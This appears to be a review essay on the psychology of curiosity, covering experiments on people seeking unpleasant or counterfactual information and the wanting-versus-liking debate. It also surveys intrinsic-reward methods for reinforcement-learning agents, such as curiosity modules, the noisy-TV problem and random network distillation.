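The integrative appraisal model of Erdemli and colleagues applies the same approach to curiosity about knowledge. Gaps in knowledge that seem relevant and manageable make people curious, but gaps that seem relevant and unmanageable make them anxious, and they avoid the information. The paper's example is someone who suspects that their spouse is having an affair. If they could then leave or repair the marriage, they may want to find out, but if they can't afford a divorce, they may prefer not to know.

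In Silvia's research, "coping potential" mostly means the ability to understand something. Here it means the ability to bear the answer, which the suspicious spouse would understand but might not feel able to live with. Someone who can't follow an algebra proof will probably be confused or bored by it, but they have no reason to dread the conclusion. Evidence that understanding increases interest is therefore not evidence that people become anxious when they feel unable to live with an answer.

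Some parts of the model have more support than others. Erdemli and colleagues cite studies in which novelty, uncertainty, personal relevance and coping potential each predicted interest or curiosity. They also use relevance to explain why people become more curious after guessing an answer, since they then want to know whether they were right. This explanation is plausible, but it interprets an earlier result rather than testing the model. The switch from curiosity to anxiety is mainly a proposal. It could explain why people avoid information, but Golman and colleagues attribute this to the extra attention people would pay to bad news.

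Researchers could test the switch by offering people the same piece of bad news and varying how much emotional support they expect afterwards. Support could make the news easier to bear without making it more useful. Varying what people could do about the news might be a worse test, because it would turn the news into instrumental information, and any extra wish to know might not be curiosity.

Erdemli and colleagues say that one case of curiosity about a gap with low relevance and low coping potential would be enough to refute their model. Trivia questions might provide such a case because their answers rarely matter, but the model counts novelty and pleasantness as parts of relevance, so a defender could call almost any intriguing question relevant. The test would work only if researchers measured relevance before they knew how curious people were.

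Erdemli and colleagues attribute much of the unpleasantness people feel when curious to other emotions, such as anxiety when the answer is threatening and frustration when it is out of reach. Of these two, only frustration could explain the discomfort of someone with a word on the tip of their tongue, because anxiety in their model makes people avoid the answer, and this person is eager to hear it.

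### Two kinds of curiosity or one?

The evidence so far supports a single kind of curiosity that can feel better or worse over two separate kinds. In the waiting experiments, the same people felt better half an hour later, although they had the same question and were about as curious as before. Someone who believes in two kinds can reply that these people moved from deprivation to interest while they waited, roughly as Noordewier predicted. But if people can move from one kind to the other without learning anything, the names only describe how curiosity feels. To show that the kinds are separate, researchers would need to find other differences, such as in how long people persist or how they react to a hint.

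Most studies ask about feelings once per question, so they can't show how feelings change within an episode of curiosity. Hsiung, Poh and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity evolves as information unfolds*, asked more often while 2,043 people watched videos of a line drawing turning into a recognisable object over 20 to 30 seconds. At points during a video, people guessed what the drawing was and rated their curiosity, their confidence and one of three feelings: enjoyment, tension or frustration. They then chose whether to keep watching. About half of them saw the finished drawing immediately if they stopped.

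Hsiung and colleagues found that more curious people were more likely to keep watching, even when they could have seen the answer at once. This is hard to explain if curiosity is simply a discomfort people want to end. They also found that curiosity could accompany positive or negative feelings, depending on how confident people were and whether they controlled when to pause and guess.

Even so, people made only about one and a half guesses per video on average, so the study has few readings from any single episode. Each person rated only one feeling, so the ratings can't show whether someone was tense and enjoying it at the same time, as people watching a close football match often are. People who stopped a video also gave no further ratings during it. If frustrated people were more likely to stop, the later ratings would make curiosity look more pleasant than it was.

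A study with a longer wait and more frequent ratings could better test whether curiosity is one state that can shift from pleasant to unpleasant or two separate kinds. Participants would wait 20 minutes for an answer and rate their curiosity, pleasure and discomfort separately every few minutes. A comparison group that already knew the answer would wait just as long, to show how much of the discomfort comes from waiting. Halfway through, the experimenter would tell some of the curious participants that the answer would come later than planned. If curiosity is one state, their pleasure should fall and their discomfort rise while their curiosity stays about the same. If there are two kinds, some people should stay comfortable and others uncomfortable about the same question, and few should switch when they learn of the delay.

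Repeatedly asking people how they feel might change their feelings by reminding them of what they don't know. Jepma and colleagues left out ratings during their scans because of a similar concern. A study should therefore ask some participants for only one rating, at a randomly chosen moment. If their answers match those of participants who gave ratings throughout, the repeated questions probably had little effect.

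## Do people seek information they will not enjoy?

In Litman's scheme, people can want information strongly but like it very little. If wanting and liking are separate for information, as Berridge found for food and drugs, people should sometimes seek information they don't expect to enjoy and don't enjoy when they get it. A single process could explain cases where someone wants an answer and then likes it.

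To test this properly, an experiment has to offer information that is itself unpleasant, not just unpleasant to obtain. Someone who risks an electric shock to learn a secret is very curious, but may still expect to enjoy learning it.

### An urge as well as a judgement

FitzGibbon and colleagues proposed that people seek information for two reasons. One is how much they think the information is worth, which depends on how uncertain they are, how much they are learning, whether the news is likely to be good and how much they have enjoyed similar information before. The other is incentive salience, an urge that doesn't depend on expecting to enjoy the answer. Enjoying the answer makes people value similar information more next time.

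The proposal predicts that people should sometimes feel a strong urge for information they don't expect to enjoy. The urge should be stronger for information they can have immediately than for information they will get later. It should also depend on their internal state, as the urge to eat depends on hunger.

### Risking a shock to find out

In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Hsee and Ruan reported four experiments in which people exposed themselves to something unpleasant for no apparent benefit. In one, 54 students waiting in a laboratory could pass the time by clicking pens supposedly left over from another study, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*. Some of the pens gave an electric shock. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that half the students knew which pens would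 shock them, while the other half knew only that some would. The students who didn't know which ones would clicked more pens and got more shocks.

Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* describes an experiment in which green pens were safe, red pens gave a shock and yellow pens might do either. People clicked 42% of the pens when the outcome was uncertain and 14% when it was certain, according to Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*. Someone who wanted a shock should have clicked the red pens, and someone who wanted a harmless click should have chosen the green ones, so the attraction of the yellow pens must have come from not knowing what they would do.

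Hsee and Ruan found the same effect with unpleasant sounds and pictures of insects. Pacific Standard's *Aren't You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* describes the sound experiment, in which 53 students sat at a screen with 48 buttons marked "nails", "water" or "?". The "nails" buttons played the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard.

Boredom could explain why students with nothing else to do clicked any pens at all. It explains their preference for the uncertain pens less easily, unless those were more entertaining. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* studied people left alone with their thoughts and a device that could shock them. Most of those who used it tried all four types of shock, and many said afterwards that they had been curious, for example about how two of the shocks differed. In a second study, people could try each strength beforehand,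 and fewer of them shocked themselves once they were alone, as one would expect if they mainly wanted to know what the shocks felt like. But a few people in each study gave themselves hundreds of shocks, and they can't have learned much from the later ones.

In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) compared curiosity with hunger. In their first experiment, 32 people who had not eaten for at least two hours watched 45 magic tricks and looked at 45 pictures of food. They rated how much they wanted to know each secret or eat each food. A wheel then showed their chance of winning a gamble, from one in six to five in six. If they won, they might get the secret or the food at the end of the session, but if they lost, they might get a longer electric shock.

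People gambled more often when they were more curious, even after the researchers controlled for the risk of a shock. The effects of curiosity and hunger on the decision did not differ significantly. Nobody received a shock, but most participants seem to have believed they might. In the later experiments, 89% rated their expectation of a shock at three or more out of five.

Curiosity does not seem to have made people overestimate their chance of winning. Lau and colleagues had another 29 people estimate their chances before each decision, and the estimates did not depend on how curious people were. Curiosity therefore seems to have made them more willing to take a risk that they judged accurately. They could still have misjudged how much they would enjoy the secret.

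The team then scanned 61 people, about half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks. The nucleus accumbens was more active when people first saw a trick, question or food that they later gambled for. During the decision, the accumbens, the caudate and the midbrain areas that supply them with dopamine were more active when people accepted the gamble. There were few differences between information and food.

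These results fit incentive salience, but they don't separate wanting from liking. Participants presumably expected to enjoy learning how a trick worked, and Lau and colleagues did not measure whether they did. The rewards also came only after the session, so participants were not giving in to an urge for something they could have immediately.

### Information that makes people feel worse

Learning about a missed opportunity is a better test, because the information itself can hurt. FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021), in *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, had people play a game in which they inflated a balloon. Players decided in advance how many times to pump it, up to 12, and earned points for every pump. If they went past the balloon's limit, it burst and they got nothing. The limit was a random number from 0 to 12, and players knew that it changed at random each round. After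 each round, they could ask to see the limit.

A player who wins will usually get bad news by looking at the balloon's limit. Suppose someone chooses five pumps and the balloon survives. Its limit must have been between 5 and 12, and in seven of those eight cases, all except 5, the player learns that they could have won more.

The researchers ran five versions of the game with 30 people in each. In one version people could look without penalty, and in the others they had to give up five points, press keys quickly for four seconds (in two versions) or wait five seconds. The loss of points was small, about 2% of the 250 points that five pumps earn at the average value of about 50 each. People looked even when there was a penalty, and they tended to feel worse afterwards. The information did little to improve their results and may have made them worse. A further experiment with 361 people confirmed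 the main findings.

Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, repeated the game with 38 people, each in a brain scanner. Participants had to wait up to six seconds if they looked. They looked after 52% of their wins and 40% of their losses. On a scale from −10 to 10, the average change in mood after a win was −0.42 when they looked and +0.47 when they did not.

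Players chose when to look, so the rounds in which they looked may have differed from the others to begin with. But the more players had missed, the worse they felt, and this was true only when they looked. Because the limits were random, this is good evidence that the information itself lowered their mood, although the average drop was small.

Players may have looked because they thought the information was useful. After finding out that they had missed a lot, they tended to pump more in the next round. They also looked more often when each pump was worth more points, and the researchers suggest that they may have been checking whether their bets were sensible. They had little to gain from checking, because with limits spread evenly from 0 to 12, six or seven pumps earn the most on average, and five pumps, about what these players chose, earn only 5% less. But a player who doesn't know that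 could reasonably want to check. *Counterfactual curiosity* (Fitzgibbon and Murayama, 2022) includes possible later usefulness among several reasons why people want to know what might have been.

Some people also choose to look at disturbing pictures. FitzGibbon and colleagues' review describes a 2017 study by Suzanne Oosterwijk, in which people saw two small pictures and chose one to enlarge. The negative pictures included open wounds and scenes of war. People chose them over neutral or positive pictures at least 30% of the time, and in some conditions more often than neutral ones. Someone choosing at random would pick the negative picture half the time, so 30% shows only that people don't always avoid such pictures. Other people had rated the pictures as negative, so the participants who enlarged them may have found them less unpleasant, or even enjoyed the thrill.

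The review also describes experiments by Kruger and Evans, who found that people would eavesdrop on a conversation about themselves even when they expected to hear insults. People were more willing to seek unwelcome information for themselves than for someone else. If they had calmly judged that it was better to know, they would probably have made the same choice for another person. An urge would explain the difference, since people don't feel each other's urges. But participants may also have been reluctant to give someone else bad news.

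### Good news is more attractive

People are still more eager for good news than for bad. In the waiting experiment in *Curiosity or savouring*, 34 people saw lotteries in which they could only win money and lotteries in which they could only lose it. They waited for the result of 55% of the win lotteries and 36% of the loss lotteries. In both kinds of lottery, they waited more often when the outcome was more uncertain. They were more willing to wait when the possible win was larger, and less willing when the possible loss was larger.

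This does not contradict FitzGibbon and colleagues' proposal, in which good news has a higher reasoned value. The proposal only requires that people still feel some attraction to information when they expect no pleasure from it. But waiting to see a loss is weak evidence of that, because someone who may have lost either 10 or 90 cents can be pleased to learn that it was only 10, and the experiment did not record how people felt when they found out.

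Three related experiments, with different participants, measured curiosity by ratings instead of by waiting. People were again less curious about losses than about wins. But they were no less curious about larger losses than about smaller ones, and in one experiment they were more curious about the larger losses. So the prospect of a large loss may put people off looking without making them less curious. Participants had a 50% chance of seeing the result whatever rating they gave, so they had no reason to give a low rating to protect themselves from bad news.

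Marvin and Shohamy found that people were more willing to wait for answers to positive trivia questions than to neutral ones. The odds of waiting were 31% higher after the researchers controlled for curiosity. Willingness to wait did not differ between negative and neutral questions. FitzGibbon and colleagues' review reports that people waited more for both positive and negative questions, but the original data show this only for positive ones.

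Marvin and Shohamy's ratings of curiosity and satisfaction provide separate measures of wanting and liking. About a week later, the participants who came back remembered 75% of the answers they had waited for. They were more likely to remember an answer when it was more satisfying than their curiosity had led them to expect. Marvin and Shohamy compare this to how animals learn from rewards that are better than expected.

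The result has a simpler interpretation. In their analysis, each extra point of curiosity multiplied the odds of remembering an answer by 1.26, and each point by which satisfaction exceeded curiosity multiplied them by 1.19. If C is curiosity and S is satisfaction, the odds are proportional to

1.26^C × 1.19^(S − C) = (1.26 / 1.19)^C × 1.19^S ≈ 1.06^C × 1.19^S

An extra point of satisfaction raises the odds of remembering an answer by 19%, while an extra point of curiosity raises them by only about 6% if satisfaction stays the same. People may remember the answers they like, whatever they expected. Either way, wanting an answer was not the same as liking it, but the difference is probably less clear than it looks because people gave both ratings after the waiting task.

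### Does it matter how soon the answer comes?

The second prediction, that people feel a stronger urge for information they can have immediately, has some support. According to the review, people in Kruger and Evans's experiments were more willing to seek negative information when they would get it at once. Liquin cites a study by Molnar and Golman in which people were less likely to work for information if it would be delayed.

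In Liquin's own experiments, effort affected people's choices but hardly changed their curiosity, even when they had already done some of the work. In the second experiment, people pressed a key 3 times (easy questions) or 12 times (hard questions) to reveal each letter of a five-letter answer, and rated their curiosity after seeing the first letter. Those who could stop chose to continue for 4.9 of the 10 easy questions and 4.1 of the 10 hard ones, but their average curiosity was almost the same, at 3.49 and 3.43.

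In the third experiment, people saw the answer to a question only if they solved a word puzzle within nine seconds. They solved 95% of the easy puzzles they attempted and 42% of the hard ones. Among those who had to attempt every puzzle, average curiosity was almost the same for questions with easy puzzles (4.18) and hard puzzles (4.17). People stayed curious even when they probably would not get the answer.

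There was a partial exception when people in the second experiment had to reveal every answer: they were slightly more curious about the easy ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. It disappeared when Liquin left out questions whose answers they were already sure of.

If a curiosity rating measured incentive salience, it should fall when people had to wait longer for the answer. But a rating could miss this kind of wanting. The choices are also hard to interpret, because waiting longer takes more of a person's time. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same dull task and varying only whether the answer came before or after it.

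Even then, a preference for the immediate answer would not prove that people feel a separate urge, because people prefer most good things sooner. In Golman and Loewenstein's model, a question is also more salient when its answer is available now. To support incentive salience in particular, researchers would need to show that an immediate answer tempts people who say they would be better off without it.

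### Is there a hunger for information?

The third prediction is the hardest to test. Hunger makes food more tempting, but no one has identified an equivalent state for information. FitzGibbon and colleagues suggest uncertainty, but note that it also raises the reasoned value of an answer. A person who becomes more eager as they become more uncertain may therefore be responding to either the temptation or the reasoned value.

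Eating also makes people less hungry, whereas an answer can raise new questions. Someone who learns how one card trick works may want to know about three more. A state that works like hunger would have to make many kinds of information more attractive at once and fade after the person had taken in enough. Hebb's isolated students may have been in such a state, or they may only have needed stimulation.

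In Lau and colleagues' shock experiments, food affected decisions more strongly than curiosity did when people were in the scanner, but not in the earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that the long preparation for the scan had made people hungrier. A similar test for curiosity could keep some people away from news, books and conversation for several hours while giving them plenty of music and exercise. If they then took greater risks for trivia answers but not for food, that would be evidence of a hunger for information.

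### Relief, misjudgement and the value of knowing

The balloon game comes closest to showing wanting without liking, but people might look because they expect relief. Someone who feels bad after learning the truth may still feel better than if they had gone on wondering. Comparing rounds in which people looked with rounds in which they did not cannot rule this out, because people may have looked when not knowing bothered them most.

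Still, relief does not easily explain when people looked. After a burst, a player often learns that a slightly smaller bet would have failed too, which can be comforting. *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* considers the related idea that people look at what they missed to manage their regret. If comfort were the main motive, players should have looked more often after bursts, but in the scanner they looked more often after wins, when the news was likely to be worse.

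Uncertainty could account for part of that difference. After a win with five pumps, eight limits are still possible (3 bits of uncertainty), compared with five after a burst (2.3 bits). But among wins, people were no more likely to look when they had pumped less, even though fewer pumps leave more limits possible.

A better test of relief would ask players whether they wanted to see the limit and then, in a random half of the rounds, do the opposite. If players look for relief, those who wanted to see the limit should feel worse when it is withheld than when it is shown. Something similar happened by accident in the two versions of the game that required key-pressing. Players pressed too slowly in 12% of rounds in one version and 8% in the other, and saw the words "try harder" instead of the limit. The researchers left these rounds out of their analysis of mood, and failing at the task could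 have spoiled a player's mood anyway.

People may also look because they do not foresee how bad they will feel. In a post about Hsee and Ruan's experiments, the blogger jdt reports that people resisted their curiosity better after thinking about how they would feel if things went badly. This suggests that at least some people hadn't considered the consequences. But it doesn't rule out an urge to look, since thinking about the consequences would also give people a stronger reason to resist that urge.

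Misjudgement is a less convincing explanation of why players looked in the balloon game, because they had dozens of chances to learn how looking made them feel. If they had been mistaken, they should have looked less as the game went on. Researchers could test this more directly by asking players, before each choice, to predict how looking would make them feel. If players correctly expected to feel worse and still looked, misjudgement would not explain their choice.

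People who expect no enjoyment from information might still value knowing the truth. A patient who dreads a diagnosis can calmly decide that it is better to know, without expecting pleasure or relief. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe reasoned desire mainly as an expectation of enjoyment, so their proposal does not easily explain this patient's choice. Seeking unpleasant information is therefore not enough to establish incentive salience. The person must also feel drawn to information that, on reflection, they would prefer not to have.

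One way to find such people would be to let players ask, before the game begins, for the "look" button to be removed. Some of those who asked would then play with the button still there. If they often pressed it, a considered wish to know would not easily explain their behaviour.

### What brain scans and drugs could add

The scans link choosing unpleasant information to brain regions that also respond to rewards. In the balloon game, the caudate and the dopamine areas of the midbrain were more active when winners decided to look than when they decided not to. Activity in the nucleus accumbens did not differ significantly, unlike in the shock experiments. Oosterwijk's team found activity in both the caudate and the accumbens when people chose to see images of death, violence or harm. However, *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* warns against concluding that the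 choice was "rewarding", because these regions are involved in many psychological processes.

Activity in the accumbens would be a poor guide to wanting even if it always reflected reward, because Berridge's experiments with rats link parts of the accumbens to liking as well. More activity there doesn't mean more pleasure, either. The more winners in the balloon game had missed, the worse they felt when they saw the limit, and the more active their accumbens and caudate were.

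Lau and colleagues recommended drug experiments in their 2020 paper, and the balloon game would suit one well. If incentive salience makes players look, a drug that weakens dopamine's effects should make them look less often after a win, but they should feel just as bad when they do look. The experiment should use the version in which looking is free, because the drug might also make people less willing to wait or work for anything.

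Researchers would also need to check that the dose was strong enough, for example by testing whether it made the same participants less eager for food. If it did, but the participants still looked at the balloon's limit as often as before, that would be good evidence against the proposal.

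## Curiosity in robots and reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers who build artificial agents write the rule that makes an agent explore, so they do not have to infer its curiosity from waiting times or brain scans. Most of them use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent observes its situation, or state, and takes an action. It then enters a new state and may receive a reward, which is a number. A chess program might get 1 for winning a game and 0 for every move before that.

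The agent also estimates the value V of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. After every step it compares this estimate with what happened:

δ = R + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives future rewards less weight. Suppose the current state has an estimated value of 4, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the next state has an estimated value of 2. With γ at 0.9, the temporal-difference error δ is 1 + 1.8 − 4 = −1.2. The step went worse than expected, so the agent lowers its estimate for the current state by a small fraction of 1.2.

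Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys to open doors. An agent that presses buttons at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Until it scores, its estimate of the reward from every action stays at zero, so no action looks better than any other.

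Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own predictions or learning:

total reward = task reward + intrinsic reward

In some experiments they leave out the task reward, to see how far an agent gets on the intrinsic reward alone.

### Four intrinsic rewards

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced artificial curiosity in 1991. As Wu describes it, the agent contains a model that learns to predict what will happen, and an extra unit rewards actions after which the prediction was wrong. For a single number,

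intrinsic reward = (observation − prediction)²

As the agent repeats these actions, the model learns from the results and its prediction error shrinks. Once the reward from one part of the world has faded, the agent gets more reward by going elsewhere.

Another approach is to reward novelty by counting. If n is the number of times the agent has visited a state,

intrinsic reward = 1 / √n

so the fourth visit earns half as much as the first. Richard Sutton had used a related reward in 1990, which grew with the time since the agent's last visit. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, point out that Sutton's reward sends the agent back to places that may have changed, whereas rewards that only decay do not.

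Counting fails when the agent sees camera images, because almost no image occurs twice. Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, describe a solution from 2016 that uses a model of how probable each image is. If the model gives an image probability p before the agent sees it and p′ afterwards, the "pseudo-count" is

n = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If one of the first ten images showed a red door, p is 1/10. After a second red door, p′ is 2/11, and the formula gives 1, the number of red doors seen before it. If the model treats similar images alike, a slightly different red door also counts as partly familiar.

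A third reward is information gain, the change in the agent's beliefs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Golman and Loewenstein use to measure surprise:

intrinsic reward = D(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

Suppose an agent thinks that a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the coin lands tails, the agent learns that it is fair and gains one bit of information. If it lands heads, the probability of two heads rises from a half to two-thirds, a gain of only 0.08 bits. An agent that already knew the coin was fair would gain nothing from either result, although it still couldn't predict the toss. Calculating this gain exactly is rarely possible for a neural network, so a 2016 method called VIME approximates it. Sun and colleagues report that VIME beat simpler methods on simulated robots, but failed about a quarter of the time on one task because of random differences between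 runs.

The fourth reward, learning progress, is the fall in prediction error:

intrinsic reward = earlier error − present error

According to Wu, Schmidhuber compared prediction errors in successive situations, while Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer compared errors in similar ones. Comparing successive situations would reward a robot for giving up on catching a ball and looking at a wall, because walls are easy to predict and its error would drop even though it had learned nothing. Comparing the wall only with earlier walls avoids this. In 2007 Oudeyer, Kaplan and Verena Hafner applied the idea to a robot dog. Ady and colleagues describe the dog as shifting its own focus through progressively more difficult situations.

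### A curiosity module, step by step

An agent that tries to predict every detail of what it sees will spend a lot of effort on things that don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps watching. Their curiosity module is designed to remove such details before it measures the error.

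1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the current image s and the next image s′ into two lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′). These are the images' features.
2. An inverse model receives both lists and guesses which action the agent took between the two images. Its mistakes train the encoder as well as the inverse model, so the encoder learns to keep whatever reveals the action.
3. A forward model receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
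4. The module compares the prediction with the real φ(s′) and pays the agent for the error.

If φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η is a constant that sets the size of the reward,

intrinsic reward = (η / 2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The double bars mean the distance between the two lists. If each list had only two numbers, and the prediction were (2, 1) and the real result (2, 3), the squared distance would be 4 and the reward would be 2η.

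When an agent turns left, the walls slide to the right across its view. The inverse model can infer the action from this movement, so the encoder learns to represent the walls. The leaves flutter in the same way whatever the agent does, so representing them doesn't help the inverse model. Pathak and colleagues also want the features to include things that can affect the agent but it cannot control, such as a car with another driver. The inverse model doesn't guarantee this, because an approaching car may not help it infer which action the agent has just taken.

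Pathak and colleagues tested their curiosity module in the video game Doom, where the only task reward was for finding a vest in a map of nine rooms. Starting 270 steps from the vest, the agent with the module learned to find it, while the same agent without the module never did. From 350 steps away, the agent with the module succeeded in 66% of runs, and an agent that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. Each agent was run only three times, so 66% presumably means two runs.

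In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward from the game got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill or dodge enemies, perhaps because dying kept it from seeing new scenes. It did not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 98 after more training there. It had reached a point it could not pass and had already learned to predict everything before that point, so it received almost no reward. Pathak and colleagues loosely compare this to boredom, although a bored person would look for something else to do and the agent only played worse.

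### The noisy television

An agent that earns rewards for prediction error can get stuck in front of a television showing random images, because training never makes the next image predictable. Suppose the screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time. In a corridor nearby, the error starts at 0.80 and halves with each visit, so by the third visit it is 0.20 and the agent earns more by watching the screen.

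| Visit | Corridor, error | Screen, error | Corridor, progress | Screen, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | | |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error should prefer the screen from the third visit on. Twenty visits to each give a total reward of 1.6 from the corridor and 5 from the screen. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward from the screen, because its prediction error there never falls.

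The curiosity module protects an agent only from noise that its actions do not affect. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the Doom agent's view with random dots, and it still found the vest every time. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and added an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed two kinds of curious agent, including one with an inverse model, though some runs eventually reached the goal.

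Noise can trap an agent even in an environment without a television. Burda and colleagues tested an agent on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the previous action at random. The agent's reward was its error in predicting the next image. It kept moving back and forth between two rooms because, near the doorway, it could not predict whether its next step would take it through.

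Learning progress avoids these traps in principle, but it is hard to measure. An agent, like a person, has to tell a real fall in error from luck, and it rarely sees the same image twice. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the agent predicts. Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The target network has random settings that never change, so it always turns the same image into the same list of numbers, though the numbers have no useful meaning. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target network's lists by training on the images the agent sees.

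intrinsic reward = ‖predictor's list − target's list‖²

The predictor makes larger errors on images unlike those it has trained on, so its error is a sign of novelty. In a test with handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor mostly on zeros and varied the number of examples of another digit in the training set. The more examples of that digit the set contained, the smaller the predictor's error on new ones.

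This removes one cause of the television problem, because the predictor works on the agent's current image and doesn't have to predict the next one. In the example with the black or white screen, the predictor has only two images to learn, so the reward soon disappears.

The table gives average scores from 2018. The third column is for an agent whose reward was its error in predicting the next image's features.

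| Game | Random network distillation | Next-image error | No intrinsic reward | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The method was the first to beat the average human score at Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Even without the game's score, the agent found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level in one run. The method made little difference on two other games, Gravitar and Solaris.

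Agents explored more when their expected intrinsic reward continued past the end of a game. Burda and colleagues compare this to a human player who risks a difficult jump to reach a secret room. A player who fails loses some time but will still have things to discover in the next game.

Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay rare in the agent's experience, and so remain novel. The agent was also poor at long-term planning. To finish the first level, it had to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that were easier to find, but it rarely did.

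The television problem returns when the screen shows a different picture each time. Each picture has a fixed correct answer, but the predictor has not trained on it. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time. Random network distillation gave its highest rewards for watching. Another solution is to estimate how much of the error is noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that agents with such an estimate explored almost as well with a television as without one.

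### Curious agents in 2025 and 2026

Random network distillation was still in common use in 2025. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes it as prominent because it is simple and works well, but says its reward is hard to interpret. The reward is a distance between two lists of numbers rather than a count of visits, and how quickly it falls depends on how the predictor learns.

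*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that uses random network distillation with one that practises reaching a specified goal. When the researchers put a noisy television in one room, the agent with random network distillation spent two to four times as long there, but its success rate fell only slightly more than the other agent's, by about 11% compared with 8%.

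Researchers have also returned to learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem and proposes Learning Progress Monitoring, which trains a second model to track changes in the first model's error. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) instead looks for progress inside the network, by comparing the small change each observation calls for in the network's settings with the running trend of earlier changes. Lasting regularities should tend to push the settings the same way, while changes caused by noise should cancel out. The paper treats prediction error, falls in that error and its own measure as stand-ins for learning progress, which it considers an abstract goal.

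*Beyond Noisy-TVs* cites the monster game of Ten and colleagues as evidence that people naturally monitor their learning progress. The game supports this only weakly, since progress had a small average effect and people who expected a test often chose the random family. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023) also describes people who searched for rewards by seeking novelty, even when this left them distracted by irrelevant randomness. An agent that never watches the noisy television may therefore explore better than a person, but it is a less accurate model of how people explore.

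### Agents with an arousal curve

Some designers copied the inverted U directly. In 2001 Rob Saunders and John Gero built an agent that judged how interesting new designs were. As Wu describes it, the agent compared each design with a map of designs it had seen before and gave it a novelty score. It then calculated curiosity as a reward minus a punishment:

curiosity = R / (1 + e^(−a(N − r))) − P / (1 + e^(−b(N − p)))

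N is the novelty score. R and P are the largest possible reward and punishment, a and b set how steeply each rises, and r and p are the novelty levels around which they rise. Suppose R is 1, P is 1.5, a and b are both 10, r is 0.3 and p is 0.7. Curiosity is then 0.12 for a familiar design (N = 0.1), 0.70 for a moderately new one (N = 0.5) and −0.32 for a very strange one (N = 0.9). Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher later used the same curve for game characters and for robots whose bodies could change shape.

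The curve comes from the nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, by way of Berlyne. Its two parts look more like those in Spielberger and Starr's theory, in which pleasant curiosity competes with anxiety. The designers chose the curve, so the agent's preference for moderate novelty is not evidence that people share it.

The agent also has no arousal level. Saunders and Gero's formula always gives the same result for the same novelty score, whereas in Hebb's theory the result would depend on how aroused the agent already was. To follow Hebb, a designer would need to add an arousal level that rises with each novel event, fades with time and shifts the peak of the curve.

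### Matching algorithms to theories

Berlyne thought that something is more novel if people have met it seldom, have not met it recently, or have met nothing like it. Counting visits captures how often an agent has met something, and Sutton's reward captures how recently. Pseudo-counts and random network distillation come closest to capturing similarity to past experience, because they can treat a new image as partly familiar. Few of the designers set out to model Berlyne's theory, but together their methods cover his account of novelty rather well.

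| Method | Closest psychological idea | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Next-image error, including the curiosity module | Berlyne's surprise | Pays only after the surprise |
| Visit counts, random network distillation | Berlyne's novelty | The newest state pays most |
| Information gain | The fall in uncertainty in Golman and Loewenstein's model | No attention to particular questions |
| Learning progress | The learning-progress hypothesis | Needs repeated attempts |
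| Saunders and Gero's curve | Optimal arousal | No level of arousal |

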